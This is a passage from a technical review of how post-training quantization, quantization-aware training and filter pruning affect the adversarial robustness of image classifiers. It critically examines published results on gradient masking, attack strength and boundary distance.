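Defensive Quantization combines rounding with a training penalty that is meant to stop disturbances from growing as they pass through the network. The penalty limits each layer's Lipschitz constant by pushing its weight matrix W toward WᵀW = I. When W satisfies this equation, its spectral norm is 1, so the layer cannot lengthen a disturbance. The table gives accuracies for Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, with FGSM at a budget of 8/255.

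| Activations | Clean, no penalty | FGSM, no penalty | FGSM, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 94.8% | 39.3% | 49.1% |
| 5 bits | 94.7% | 30.2% | 51.8% |
| 4 bits | 93.9% | 19.0% | 49.8% |
| 3 bits | 92.8% | 14.1% | 51.3% |
| 2 bits | 84.9% | 8.5% | 50.4% |
| 1 bit | 42.0% | 9.0% | 51.3% |

Without the penalty, rounding to 5 bits barely reduced clean accuracy but lowered FGSM accuracy by 9 points. With it, every rounded network did slightly better than the full-precision one. Most of the improvement came from the penalty, which raised the full-precision network's accuracy by 9.8 points, while rounding added at most another 2.7. With a penalty about a third as strong, only the 1-bit network beat the full-precision one.

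FGSM takes only one step, so these figures are weaker evidence about the boundary than they seem. PGD at the same budget reduced the accuracy of the ordinary full-precision network to 1%. Nearly all its images were therefore within 8/255 of a boundary before any rounding, and rounding could hardly increase that share. The fall from 39.3% to 19.0% shows that a single step reached a boundary more often in the 4-bit network, but it does not show that the boundary was closer. PGD also reduced a 1-bit network with a stronger penalty to 4%, although FGSM left it at 53%. Under PGD at 2/255, this network was modestly more accurate than the ordinary one, at 62% against 56%.

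### Larger decision regions from coarser weights

Gorsline and colleagues explain their result with a geometric model. They assume that the input space is a cube divided into simplices (the n-dimensional equivalents of triangles and tetrahedra), that each simplex is one decision region, and that the images are spread evenly inside each region.

The largest ball that fits in an n-dimensional simplex has radius h = nV/S, where V is the simplex's volume and S its surface area. Lines from the ball's centre to the corners of the simplex divide it into n + 1 pyramids of height h, each with one face of the simplex as its base. A random point in such a pyramid is on average h/(n + 1) from the base. In a triangle this is a third of the radius, but with 784 inputs it is 1/785 of it, because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional simplex lies close to its surface.

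The size of the simplices comes from an older result by Draghici on how finely a network with limited weight precision can divide a cube. For weights of q bits and large n, it gives a longest edge of at most √n / 2^q. Gorsline and colleagues assume that every simplex is regular and has edges of exactly this length, which gives

mean distance ≈ 1 / (2^(q + 1/2) × n^(3/2))

Removing one bit therefore doubles the mean distance to the boundary.

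The formula is a very poor estimate of real distances. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so with 8-bit weights the formula gives a mean distance of 1 / (362 × 21,952), or about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. Changing one pixel by one brightness level out of 255 is a perturbation of 0.0039, about 30,000 times that distance.

Gorsline and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 100 units on MNIST, with weights of 1 to 10 bits, and attacked them with FGSM at strengths from 0 to 0.5. More bits gave higher accuracy under very weak attacks, but fewer bits did better under stronger ones, and 1-bit weights did best. Accuracy was nearly the same at every bit-width at a strength of 0.01, which they call the critical attack strength. It corresponds to an L2 length of 0.01 × √784 = 0.28, about two million times the mean distance the formula gives at 8 bits.

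The paper uses the model only to set a lower bound on accuracy under attack, and acknowledges that real networks do much better. The model assumes that training makes every cut that the weight precision allows, but a network with 100 hidden units lacks the capacity to divide the input space so finely, and doesn't need to. Real digits also aren't spread evenly through their regions. In a second experiment, coarse regions reduced accuracy even without an attack. Networks with very low bit-widths scored close to 50%, no better than guessing, on a task with two inputs and two interleaved spirals.

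The formula doesn't predict the effect of PTQ accurately either. It predicts that distance increases 64-fold from 8 bits to 2, but the 10th-percentile distance in Kiselev's digit classifier fell by about three-quarters.

### Weights or activations?

The two results are compatible because the experiments changed different things. Lin and colleagues rounded activations in deep convolutional networks that classify photographs. Gorsline and colleagues rounded weights, but not activations, in shallow networks that classify digits. A disturbance in their networks therefore had only one hidden layer in which to grow and no activation rounding to magnify it.

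*Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre, 2019) compared rounding the weights alone with rounding both weights and activations, in convolutional networks of the same architecture trained on CIFAR-10 with 1 to 4 bits. Rounding the weights alone made little difference under any of five attacks. Under FGSM, for example, accuracy was 12% at full precision and between 11% and 19% with rounded weights. This result supports neither the idea that coarse weights protect a network nor the idea that all rounding makes it easier to fool.

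Rounding activations had a larger effect, but studies differ on whether it raised or lowered accuracy under attack. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 with rounding and attacked them with PGD at a budget of only 1/255. Accuracy under attack rose by 33.5 points with 2-bit activations and by 7.3 points with 2-bit weights. Lin and colleagues had found a large fall with FGSM at 8/255. Because the attacks and budgets differ, the contrast could partly reflect a real change in the boundary, or attacks that work better on one network than on another.

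### Gradient masking and how to detect it

Rounding has zero gradient between its jumps, so a gradient-based attack on a model with rounded activations has no direction to follow. An attacker can instead use the straight-through estimator, which computes gradients as if the activations were unrounded. This usually gives a useful direction, but it doesn't account for where the rounding thresholds are, so the attack can miss a nearby decision boundary.

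Gradients can also vanish when no activation is rounded. *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (Gupta and Ajanthan, 2020) studied networks trained with 1-bit weights and traced the problem partly to the softmax function, which turns class scores into probabilities. The gradient of the usual training loss is proportional to the difference between these probabilities and the correct answer. If there are two classes and the correct one scores 20 higher, the wrong class has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so the gradient is almost zero.

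Dividing all the scores by 10 reduces the margin to 2 and raises that probability to 12%. The decision boundary stays where it was, but the attack now has a gradient to follow. Gupta and Ajanthan choose the scaling factor automatically. These are their CIFAR-10 accuracies before rescaling, under PGD at 8/255 with 20 random starting points:

| Network | Full precision | 1-bit weights | 1-bit weights and activations |
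|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.5% | 93.2% | 87.7% |
| ResNet-18, PGD | 0.0% | 17.9% | 1.9% |
| VGG-16, clean | 93.3% | 91.5% | 89.7% |
| VGG-16, PGD | 0.0% | 38.5% | 59.3% |

After rescaling, the attacks succeeded on almost every image. The apparent robustness of the binary VGG-16 therefore came almost entirely from failed attacks.

Rescaling is a particularly clean check because it cannot move the boundary. Other checks compare attacks of different kinds:

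- More steps or starting points should lower accuracy if the attack is stuck. For the fully binary VGG-16, PGD left 78.0% with one starting point and 59.3% with 20.
- An attack that only queries the network, without using gradients, should normally do no better than one that uses them. If it does, the gradients are misleading.
- A perturbation computed on another network should normally be less effective than one computed on the target itself. If it is more effective, the direct attack has missed it.

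Lin and colleagues applied the last check to an earlier defence by Rakin and colleagues, which rounds activations after a tanh function. They trained ResNet-18 networks adversarially and rounded the activations to 2 bits. Under direct PGD, the tanh network kept 71.0% accuracy and a full-precision network kept 50.5%. But the tanh network did worse against perturbations computed on a separate VGG-16 than under direct attack, keeping 61.6% while the full-precision network kept 65.6%. A network with ordinary 2-bit ReLU activations kept 48.9% under direct attack and 59.4% under the transferred attack, which suggests neither masking nor protection.

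The same check casts doubt on part of Defensive Quantization. Without adversarial training, the method raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under direct FGSM at 8/255 from 39% to 53%. Under perturbations transferred from a VGG-16, accuracy fell from 63% to 59% with FGSM and from 64% to 50% with PGD. Lin and colleagues write that the method consistently improves robustness to transferred attacks, but on CIFAR-10 it did so only when combined with adversarial training.

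On ImageNet, gradient masking appears most clearly at 1 bit. *ODG-Q* (2022) reports PGD results for ResNet-18 networks trained with quantized weights and activations. At a budget of 2/255, the 1-bit network kept 37.2% accuracy under the direct attack but only 26.7% under the transferred attack, so the direct attack failed on many images that could be misclassified. The 4-bit network kept 17.5% under the direct attack and 55.3% under the transferred one, which is normal because direct attacks are usually stronger. Direct attacks alone would make the 1-bit network look about twice as robust as the 4-bit one.

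### Query-based attacks can fail too

Avoiding gradients does not always solve the problem. The ZOO attack estimates each slope by raising and lowering one pixel slightly and comparing the results. The estimate is zero if neither change pushes an activation over a rounding threshold, and it can be very large if one does. In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) estimated gradients this way for a small CIFAR-10 ResNet and found that 70% of the entries were zero at full precision and 88% after PTQ to 8 bits.

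Bernhard and colleagues compared ZOO with two other attacks, SPSA and Carlini-Wagner (CW). SPSA is a query-based attack better suited to noisy functions. CW searches for the smallest L2 perturbation, and here it used the straight-through estimator. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies for networks whose weights and activations were both rounded during training. FGSM and SPSA had an L-infinity budget of about 0.03.

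| Bits | Clean | FGSM | SPSA | ZOO | CW | Mean CW perturbation (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 89% | 12% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0.58 |
| 4 | 88% | 18% | 0% | 73% | 5% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 88% | 17% | 0% | 76% | 9% | 0.55 |
| 2 | 87% | 19% | 0% | 83% | 6% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 79% | 66% | 16% | 56% | 11% | 0.78 |

ZOO almost always failed against the 2-bit network, but SPSA fooled it on every image. The mean CW perturbation at 2 to 4 bits was within about 5% of the full-precision value, so these networks' decision boundaries were about as far from the images as the original network's. The 1-bit network needed perturbations a third larger, but it was also less accurate, and attacks had trouble finding a direction in which to perturb the image. The larger perturbations could mean either that its boundary was farther away or that the attack stopped too early.

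When ZOO succeeded on the 2-bit network, its perturbations had a mean length of 0.13, compared with 0.60 for CW. Bernhard and colleagues think that ZOO's gradient estimates are more accurate when they work. But selection may explain much of the difference, because ZOO lowered accuracy by only about 4 points, and its few successes probably came from images that were already very close to a boundary.

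### Claims that quantization protects a network

In *Relative Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020), Duncan, Komendantskaya and colleagues applied true post-training quantization to small fully connected networks, rounding them to 8 bits without retraining. They used a verification tool to generate changed versions of each test image and sorted the images by whether any changed version fooled the original network. They then gave the same changed images to the 8-bit network.

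The 8-bit network resisted every change on 98.6% to 99.7% of the images for which the original network had done so, depending on the dataset and the search settings. On the other images, many of the changes that had fooled the original network no longer worked. On CIFAR-10, only 52% also fooled the 8-bit network when each pixel change was very small, compared with about 90% when the pixel changes were largest. Duncan and colleagues conclude that rounding may filter out adversarial noise and improve a network's resilience.

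A small random shift of the boundary would produce the same results. An image perturbed just enough to cross the original boundary has about an even chance of being classified correctly again after the boundary moves slightly, so a 52% success rate can be explained without assuming that quantization filters out perturbations. Larger perturbations push images further past the boundary and still work after it moves. Duncan and colleagues did not search for new perturbations on the 8-bit network, so they could have missed images that quantization had brought closer to a boundary. Their results are more consistent with an 8-bit boundary that stayed close to the original, as Kiselev later measured on digits, than with one that moved away from the images.

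Costa and Pinto applied post-training quantization to three small classifiers for microcontrollers and concluded that the average distance to the decision boundary increases as precision falls, citing Gorsline and colleagues' model in support. Their evidence includes the Boundary Attack, which starts from a misclassified picture and moves toward the original while checking only the predicted label. On CIFAR-10, the attack needed a mean L2 perturbation of 0.19 at full precision and 1.38 at 8 bits.

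Other results from the same network contradict this conclusion. The table shows the 8-bit network's accuracy under several attacks, compared with 87.5% on clean images. AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD with two other attacks, including the query-based Square Attack.

| Attack | Network used to compute the perturbation | Accuracy | Mean L2 perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square (L-infinity) | 8-bit | 82.3% | 0.36 |
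| Square (L-infinity) | Full precision | 29.9% | 0.65 |
| Boundary | 8-bit | 6.5% | 1.38 |
| AutoAttack | Full precision | 9.8% | 0.17 |

The transferred AutoAttack perturbations fooled the 8-bit network on most images, with a mean length an eighth of the 1.38 that the Boundary Attack needed. Rounding them to whole brightness levels, as the input format requires, would leave them no longer than about 0.22. Most images were therefore about as close to a boundary as the Boundary Attack had found them to be at full precision, and its perturbations were longer on the 8-bit network mainly because it had difficulty attacking that network. Costa and Pinto recognize the masking in the Square results but still treat the longer perturbations as evidence of a farther boundary.

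DeepFool's perturbations transferred poorly, reducing the full-precision CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 6.6% but the 8-bit network's only to 78.4%. DeepFool stops almost as soon as it crosses a boundary, and its perturbations here changed each pixel value by about a quarter of one brightness level on average. Converting the picture to 8-bit input would erase most of these changes before they reached the first layer. The poor transfer is therefore weak evidence about where the boundary lies.

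In *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks*, Shrestha and Großmann (2024) attacked networks they had trained from scratch with 1- to 16-bit weights and activations. In a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the CW attack succeeded on almost every image at every bit-width, but the mean L2 perturbation rose from 0.11 at full precision to 0.16 at 8 bits, 0.25 at 4 bits, 0.36 at 2 bits and 0.82 at 1 bit. They consider this limited protection because larger perturbations are easier to notice.

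The trend could be partly real, but the set-up makes it hard to interpret. The attack had to make the wrong class win by a score gap of 5, so a network with smaller scores needs a longer perturbation even if its decision boundary is no farther away. Each search also had only 25 steps, which may have been too few to shorten the perturbations in the low-bit networks.

Separate training also makes the results harder to compare across bit widths. Under FGSM, accuracy was 12% at full precision, 14% at 1 bit and 37% at 16 bits. Rounding to 16 bits should barely change a network, so the 37% probably comes from differences in training. The quantization method, DoReFa, also limits activations to a fixed range, which can change a network even when the rounding is very fine.

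### What changes when retraining follows

Li, Meng and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement in the literature comes from mixing different procedures. They compared several of these on CIFAR-10 using the same ResNet-20 architecture. Each table cell shows clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD at 8/255.

| Bits for weights and activations | Ordinary network, PTQ | Adversarially trained network, PTQ | Adversarially trained network, then ordinary QAT |
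|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 92.2%, 0.0% | 77.1%, 46.4% | 90.9%, 0.0% |
| 8 | 92.0%, 0.0% | 77.0%, 46.6% | 90.5%, 0.0% |
| 6 | 91.8%, 0.0% | 77.0%, 47.7% | 90.3%, 0.1% |
| 4 | 87.9%, 0.0% | 76.2%, 47.8% | 89.0%, 0.1% |

An ordinary network had zero accuracy under this attack both before and after PTQ. A robust network stayed robust, with accuracy under attack within 1.5 points of the original at every bit width except 2, where PTQ failed to produce a usable network. The paper's text describes this accuracy as decreasing with fewer bits, but the figures show a slight increase. Without results from a stronger attack, gradient masking could explain a change of this size.

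The largest effect in the table, shown in the last column, comes from fine-tuning the robust network on clean images, not from rounding. This fine-tuning removed nearly all the network's robustness, even at 32 bits. When Li, Meng and colleagues used adversarial examples during QAT instead, the network kept 48.5% accuracy under attack at 4 bits.

Retraining also affects the ImageNet evidence. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Quantized Models*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made quantized versions of one full-precision ResNet-18 using three methods that retrain the network (DoReFa, PACT and LSQ). They attacked each version with FGSM, three forms of PGD and AutoAttack, and counted an image as robust only if every attack failed. The table gives the share of robust images at the smallest of three attack budgets.

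| Bits | Clean accuracy (DoReFa) | DoReFa | PACT | LSQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 71.06% | 1.30% | 1.30% | 1.30% |
| 8 | 71.51% | 1.49% | 1.50% | 1.36% |
| 6 | 71.15% | 1.11% | 1.94% | 1.49% |
| 4 | 70.60% | 2.86% | 4.03% | 1.78% |
| 2 | 62.31% | 5.55% | failed to train | 3.73% |

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues conclude that networks with fewer bits are more robust to attack. None of their attacks succeeded on the images that account for the gain, but the gain never exceeds 4.3 points, and every network's accuracy fell to zero at the two larger attack budgets. At 8 bits, the differences from full precision are at most 0.2 points.

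Their results also suggest gradient masking, since LSQ networks did well under FGSM and PGD but were vulnerable to AutoAttack. *RobustMQ* (2023), a fuller version of the benchmark, finds the same reversal when it compares LSQ with the other two methods. Attacks that use only gradients can therefore rank quantization methods in the wrong order, just as they sometimes missed adversarial examples that exact verification found in small PTQ networks. *RobustMQ* also finds that quantized MobileNetV2 networks are more robust than quantized ResNets.

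Vision transformers have been less thoroughly examined with small perturbations.

*Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) tests PTQ versions of two of these networks, Swin-S and DeiT-B, against adversarial patches. A patch replaces a small area of the picture and can change those pixels by any amount. The success rate of one patch attack fell from 92% at 32 bits to 62% at 8 bits for Swin-S, and from 94% to 65% for DeiT-B. Rounding to 8 bits clearly interfered with these patches, but patches differ so much from small perturbations that the drop does not show whether the nearest boundary moved.

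*Understanding vision transformer robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection* (2026) reports that, even without an attack, four small transformers lost between 12 and 17 points of accuracy after PTQ to 4 bits, but relatively little at 8 and 6 bits. An attack experiment on such a network would need to separate this loss from any change in boundary distance, for example by measuring the shortest perturbation only on images that both the original and quantized networks classify correctly.

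## Theory and attack experiments on filter-pruned image classifiers

The effect of filter pruning is rarely as easy to isolate as that of PTQ, because researchers almost always fine-tune a network after deleting its filters. An attack on the finished network therefore tests the combined effect of deletion and fine-tuning. Theorists can study deletion alone, but much of their work covers related problems, such as deleting single weights or training a network to be easy to prune.

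### Why some sparsity may help and more may hurt

In a linear classifier, deleting a weight can move the boundary closer in one norm and farther away in another. Let the "cat" score minus the "dog" score be 2x₁ + x₂. At the point (2, 1), this difference is 5, so the boundary is 5/√5 ≈ 2.24 units away in L2 and 5/3 ≈ 1.67 in L-infinity. Deleting the smaller weight reduces the difference to 4 and makes the distance 2 in both norms.

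Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, derived the general rule. If two classes are equally common and a linear classifier has accuracy t on each, the average L2 distance to the boundary, counting misclassified images as zero, is

(t / 2) × w · (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖w‖₂

Here w is the list of weights, and μ₊ and μ₋ are the average correctly classified images of the two classes. The distance is greatest when w points along the difference between those averages. Deleting weights seldom brings w closer to that direction, so it seldom increases the L2 distance. They prove an upper limit on accuracy under FGSM, an L-infinity attack. This limit has the same form but is divided by the attack budget times the sum of the absolute weights, and sparse weights can raise it.

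Their experiments on telling the digits 1 and 7 apart agree with this. They repeatedly deleted the smallest third of the remaining weights and retrained. FGSM accuracy tended to rise, but the first round of pruning slightly shortened the average L2 distance, from 2.010 to 2.001.

In a deep network, the guaranteed distance is the score gap divided by a local Lipschitz constant. Guo and colleagues assume that each hidden-layer weight is deleted at random with some probability, and prove that the expected Lipschitz constant is at most c(1 − η), where c depends on the original weights and η grows with the probability of deletion. Sparser networks should therefore have larger guaranteed distances, provided the score gap does not also shrink.

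At practical levels of sparsity, however, the guaranteed reduction is almost nothing. In the proof, η comes from the chance that random deletion switches off the entire last hidden layer. For a unit with 300 inputs, half of them zero, the chance that deleting 90% of its weights leaves no active input is 0.95³⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10 million, and this would have to happen to every unit in the layer at once. Real pruning also differs from the proof because it deletes the smallest weights instead of random ones, and retraining changes the remaining weights.

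The measurements are more informative than the theorem. Guo and colleagues pruned small MNIST networks and deeper CIFAR-10 networks in rounds, retraining after each. Moderate sparsity raised both FGSM accuracy and the L2 distance that attacks needed, and heavy sparsity lowered them. The L2 distance sometimes fell sharply before clean accuracy did. They also tested two extremely sparse MNIST networks from earlier work:

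| Network | Weights deleted | FGSM accuracy | Mean DeepFool distance (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | 0% | 26.6% | 1.39 |
| LeNet-300-100 | 98.2% | 38.2% | 1.11 |
| LeNet-5 | 0% | 78.9% | 2.72 |
| LeNet-5 | 99.1% | 67.9% | 1.74 |

In LeNet-300-100, a fully connected network, pruning raised accuracy under FGSM by 12 points but shortened the DeepFool distance by a fifth. The two attacks use different norms, so both results could be right, as in the linear example. FGSM may also have missed more of the nearby boundary in the pruned network.

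Training toward sparsity can produce the same rise and fall without deleting anything. When Guo and colleagues added a penalty on the absolute weights of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, the mean DeepFool distance rose from 2.78 to 3.17. In a sparser version, it fell to 2.08. Clean accuracy stayed between 99.1% and 99.2%. They argue that a network with spare capacity can lose some connections without harm, but an over-pruned one can no longer separate the classes well.

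All of these experiments pruned individual weights. Filter pruning is coarser, so it would probably become harmful at a lower share of deleted weights.

### How a few strong filters can make a network sensitive

A network is easy to filter-prune if a few filters hold most of its weight and the others contribute little. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) argue that this property also makes a network easier to attack, even if it is never pruned.

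Their argument starts with the row sum of a unit, which is the sum of the absolute values of its weights. If every input to the unit changes by at most δ, its output changes by at most δ times the row sum. The largest row sum in a layer, written ‖W‖∞, therefore limits how much an L-infinity disturbance can grow in that layer.

Suppose the row sums add up to S, and the k largest make up all but a share ε of the total. Their average is (1 − ε)S/k, so the largest is at least that. If the k-th largest is (1 − β) times the largest, then

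(1 − ε)S / k ≤ ‖W‖∞ ≤ (1 − ε)S / ((1 − β)k)

Concentrating the same total in fewer rows, so that k is smaller, pushes both limits up. To separate the layer's shape from its overall scale, Barsbey and colleagues then replace S with a multiple of ‖W‖_F, the square root of the sum of squared weights:

‖W‖∞ ≤ [(1 − ε) / (1 − β)] × [(√(h k_r) + h ε_r) / k] × ‖W‖_F

The layer has h units, and k_r and ε_r describe how concentrated the weights are within each row. A smaller k_r lowers the bound, so sparsity within rows has the opposite effect to sparsity across rows. In a test on MNIST, penalizing individual weights offset some of the harm from concentrating weight in a few rows.

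Multiplying the layers' bounds gives a bound for the whole network. Barsbey and colleagues tighten it with a correction for alignment, because a strong direction in one layer matters less if the next layer barely responds to it. For two classes and the logistic loss, an attack of size δ can raise the average loss by at most the product of δ, this tightened bound and the norm of the final layer's weights. The proof covers fully connected ReLU networks without biases and, for simplicity, assumes that every hidden layer has the same width and is equally compressible.

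A higher upper bound on the loss does not necessarily mean that the decision boundary is closer. In small MNIST networks, the bound was about ten times the measured loss increase. The two were closely correlated (0.947), but this test varied the rank of the weight matrices, not the concentration of weight in rows.

#### Trained to be compressible, or pruned afterwards?

If a layer has 64 filters with equal norms and training moves all the weight evenly into eight of them while keeping the sum of squares fixed, the norm of each of the eight grows by a factor of √8, or 2.83. A perturbation that matches one of those filters then has 2.83 times its former effect, and deleting the 56 empty filters afterwards does not change this.

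Deleting 56 filters from the original layer instead leaves the other eight with their original norms, so the largest row sum does not grow. The theory therefore explains a weakness that arises in training, before any filter is removed, but does not predict that deletion makes a trained network more sensitive. This is consistent with the earlier point that deletion can't raise a layer's spectral norm.

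Most of the experiments therefore compare unpruned networks. In one, Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained Swin Transformer on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, with a penalty that pushes whole rows of weights toward zero. They then attacked it with AutoPGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step sizes, using perturbations of up to 2/255.

| Strength of penalty | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
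|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.9% | 38.4% |
| 0.01 | 88.0% | 32.6% |
| 0.05 | 88.1% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 87.5% | 8.3% |

Clean accuracy barely reflects the change. Adversarial accuracy also fell in convolutional networks, including a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack and the query-based Square Attack. Very mild penalties slightly raised robustness in ResNet-18 and a Wide ResNet, much as moderate sparsity did in Guo and colleagues' experiments.

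Experiments with universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a network on many images, provide evidence that the weakness lies in a few shared directions. In fully connected networks, concentrating the weight in fewer rows made these patterns more effective. Increasing the overall size of the weights made attacks tailored to each image more effective, but not universal ones. A related test used a network whose first layer was nearly low-rank, meaning it responded strongly to only a few directions. Perturbations for 100 images lined up mostly with those directions, whereas in an ordinary network they spread over all 20 directions tested.

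Two further experiments did delete filters, from ResNet-18s adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. In the first, without fine-tuning, a network trained to be compressible kept much more of its clean and adversarial accuracy under heavy pruning than an ordinary one did. However, it did not match the ordinary network's unpruned performance at any pruning level.

In the other experiment, Barsbey and colleagues pruned an ordinary network and then fine-tuned it. As they pruned more, adversarial accuracy fell much faster than clean accuracy, and the difference was larger than before fine-tuning. This happened even when the fine-tuning used adversarial examples. Fine-tuning thus restored clean accuracy more than it restored the distance to the boundary.

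### When a unit can go without moving the boundary

In a small enough network, we can identify exactly which units the decision boundary depends on. *On the Decision Boundaries of Neural Networks* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2020) studies two-class ReLU networks with one hidden layer. If the classes are "cat" and "dog", the units that favour "cat" are grouped into one function and those that favour "dog" into another, and the boundary lies where the two functions are equal. Each function corresponds to a zonotope, to which every unit contributes one line segment.

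The convex hull of the two zonotopes is the smallest convex shape that contains both. Its edges are perpendicular to the flat pieces of a surface that includes the decision boundary. If deleting a unit removes only corners inside the hull, neither the hull nor the boundary changes.

For a unit that only favours "dog", the condition has a simple meaning: the unit must be off wherever "dog" wins or ties. Deleting it can then only strengthen "cat" in places where "cat" was winning already. With positive inputs, consider

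g = 2 relu(x₁) − relu(x₂) − relu(x₁ − x₂)

The last unit is active only where x₁ exceeds x₂. In that region, g equals x₁, so the classifier predicts "cat" with or without that unit, and the boundary stays at x₂ = 2x₁.

Deleting the unit does not move the boundary, but it changes every quantity measured at the image. At the point (2, 1), the gap rises from 2 to 3 and the sensitivity from 1 to 2.24, so the first-order estimate of the boundary distance drops from 2 to 1.34. The true distance is 1.34 both before and after.

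Alfarra and colleagues used the geometry to design a pruning method that looks for sparser weights whose line segments stay close to the original ones. In a LeNet on MNIST, keeping a tenth of the neurons lowered accuracy from 98.8% to 98.0%. They also deleted more than 90% of the weights in the fully connected layers of AlexNet and VGG-16 with little loss of accuracy. The theorem does not cover networks this deep, so they applied the method to one pair of layers at a time. They judged the results by accuracy, which cannot show that the boundaries stayed in place.

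They also drew the hull for a network with two inputs and 40 hidden units, after deleting its smallest weights and retraining it. The hull kept roughly the same orientation when retraining started from the network's original initial values, but turned much further with three other choices of starting values. Although these pictures show only a toy network, they suggest that how a network is retrained can affect its boundary as much as which weights are removed.

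### Does filter pruning work as a defence?

Jordao and Pedrini (2021), in *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, propose pruning as a defence in its own right. They deleted a tenth of the filters in a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned it for 200 epochs on clean images. Accuracy under FGSM attack at 8/255 rose from 21.6% to 25.3%, and clean accuracy rose by 0.6 points. The same procedure raised FGSM accuracy by 0.6 points in MobileNetV2 and lowered it by 2.2 points in VGG-16.

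Their own transfer experiment casts doubt on the gain in ResNet-56. It tested each version of the network on perturbations from several sources:

| Network used to compute the perturbations | Accuracy of original ResNet-56 | Accuracy of pruned ResNet-56 |
|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet-56 | 21.6% | 32.7% |
| Pruned ResNet-56 | 33.9% | 25.3% |
| MobileNetV2 | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| Pruned MobileNetV2 | 69.7% | 70.0% |

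The original and pruned networks did equally well against perturbations from MobileNetV2, which favour neither version. Each resisted the other's perturbations better than its own, by about 12 percentage points for the original and 7 for the pruned network. Jordao and Pedrini read the 32.7% as further evidence that pruning protects a network, but by the same reasoning the 33.9% would be evidence that leaving a network unpruned protects it. A simpler explanation is that pruning and fine-tuning moved the boundary toward some images and away from others.

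The choice of filters also mattered little. Five ranking rules, including the L1 norm, gave FGSM gains of 3.0 to 4.3 points. When Jordao and Pedrini trained the pruned architecture from random weights, the gain was 3.6 points with one training schedule and 1.6 with another, compared with 3.7 for fine-tuning. Changing the length of training therefore changed the gain by 2.0 points, about half of the gain from fine-tuning. They do not describe training the unpruned network for 200 extra epochs as a control, so part of the 3.7 points may not come from pruning.

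One of their experiments does isolate the effect of deletion, by removing one filter at a time without fine-tuning and checking whether adversarial accuracy rose. Under FGSM, it rose for about 80% of the filters if they allowed clean accuracy to fall by up to one point, but for only 8% if they allowed no fall. They counted any increase, even one more correctly classified test image, and do not report the typical size. FGSM takes one large step, so a slight change in the gradient can make the attack fail even when the boundary is no farther away. The result is interesting because so many filters had the same effect, but the experiment needs to be repeated with a stronger attack.

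### Pruning methods with similar clean accuracy

*One Less Reason for Filter-Pruning* (Zhong, You et al., 2023) compared more than ten pruning methods, starting from the same trained network where possible and allowing about 300 epochs of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. The table gives some of the results for ResNet-56 after pruning removed roughly 40% of its computation. The figures for each pruned network come from the epoch with the best clean accuracy.

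| Method | Clean | FGSM, 0.01 | FGSM, 0.1 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 93.2% | 75.2% | 39.6% | 42.6% |
| Filters with smallest L1 norm | 92.6% | 73.0% | 41.3% | 41.8% |
| FPGM | 93.6% | 75.3% | 43.2% | 43.6% |
| LRF | 93.9% | 73.5% | 25.6% | 34.9% |
| HRank | 92.3% | 72.3% | 19.1% | 32.5% |
| SR-GKP | 94.1% | 75.9% | 42.6% | 43.9% |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that networks pruned with modern methods can have similar clean accuracy but very different robustness. The differences are large under FGSM at 0.1, but that attack changes each pixel by about 25 brightness levels in a single step. A step that large can move an image well past the nearest decision boundary, so the attack's success depends partly on where the image lands. At a budget of 0.01, which is closer to a small perturbation, every pruned network in the table is within 3 points of the original.

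The PGD attack was also weak. It took three steps of 2/255, so if it started from the clean image, it could change a pixel by at most 6/255, less than its budget of 8/255. It left the unpruned ResNet-56 with 42.6% accuracy, whereas in experiments by Li, Meng and colleagues, PGD with the same budget reduced an ordinary ResNet-20 to zero. In nearly all these networks, most images probably lie within 8/255 of a boundary. LRF and HRank may have scored lower because a short attack reaches those boundaries more easily.

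#### Choosing kernels by their smoothness

SR-GKP, Zhong and colleagues' own method, chooses what to prune partly by kernel smoothness. A kernel is the small grid of weights, usually 3 × 3, that a filter applies to one input channel. To measure smoothness, they square the weights, take the differences between neighbouring squared weights and add up the absolute values. A low total means a smooth kernel. Smoothness here is a property of the weights and does not directly indicate the shape of a decision boundary.

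The idea comes from earlier work suggesting that rough kernels make a network rely on fine, high-frequency detail, which small perturbations can easily imitate. Zhong and colleagues found some support for this in pruned networks. On CIFAR-10 images reduced to their finer detail, the unpruned network classified 50.8% correctly and three pruned ones between 55.5% and 57.5%. But the network pruned by L1 norm scored 56.1% and was about as robust as the original under PGD, so reliance on fine detail doesn't predict these attack results well.

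SR-GKP sorts filters into groups and deletes the same kernels from every filter in a group, rather than deleting whole filters. This leaves a dense network that ordinary hardware can run. Choosing kernels by smoothness alone badly damaged clean accuracy, so the method combines smoothness with a measure that keeps the kernels different from one another.

#### How far fine-tuning decides the outcome

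On ImageNet, Zhong and colleagues applied SR-GKP to two ResNet-50s and fine-tuned them for up to 100 epochs. They had trained one of the models themselves and taken the other from a public library. Comparing the two helps show where the final robustness comes from.

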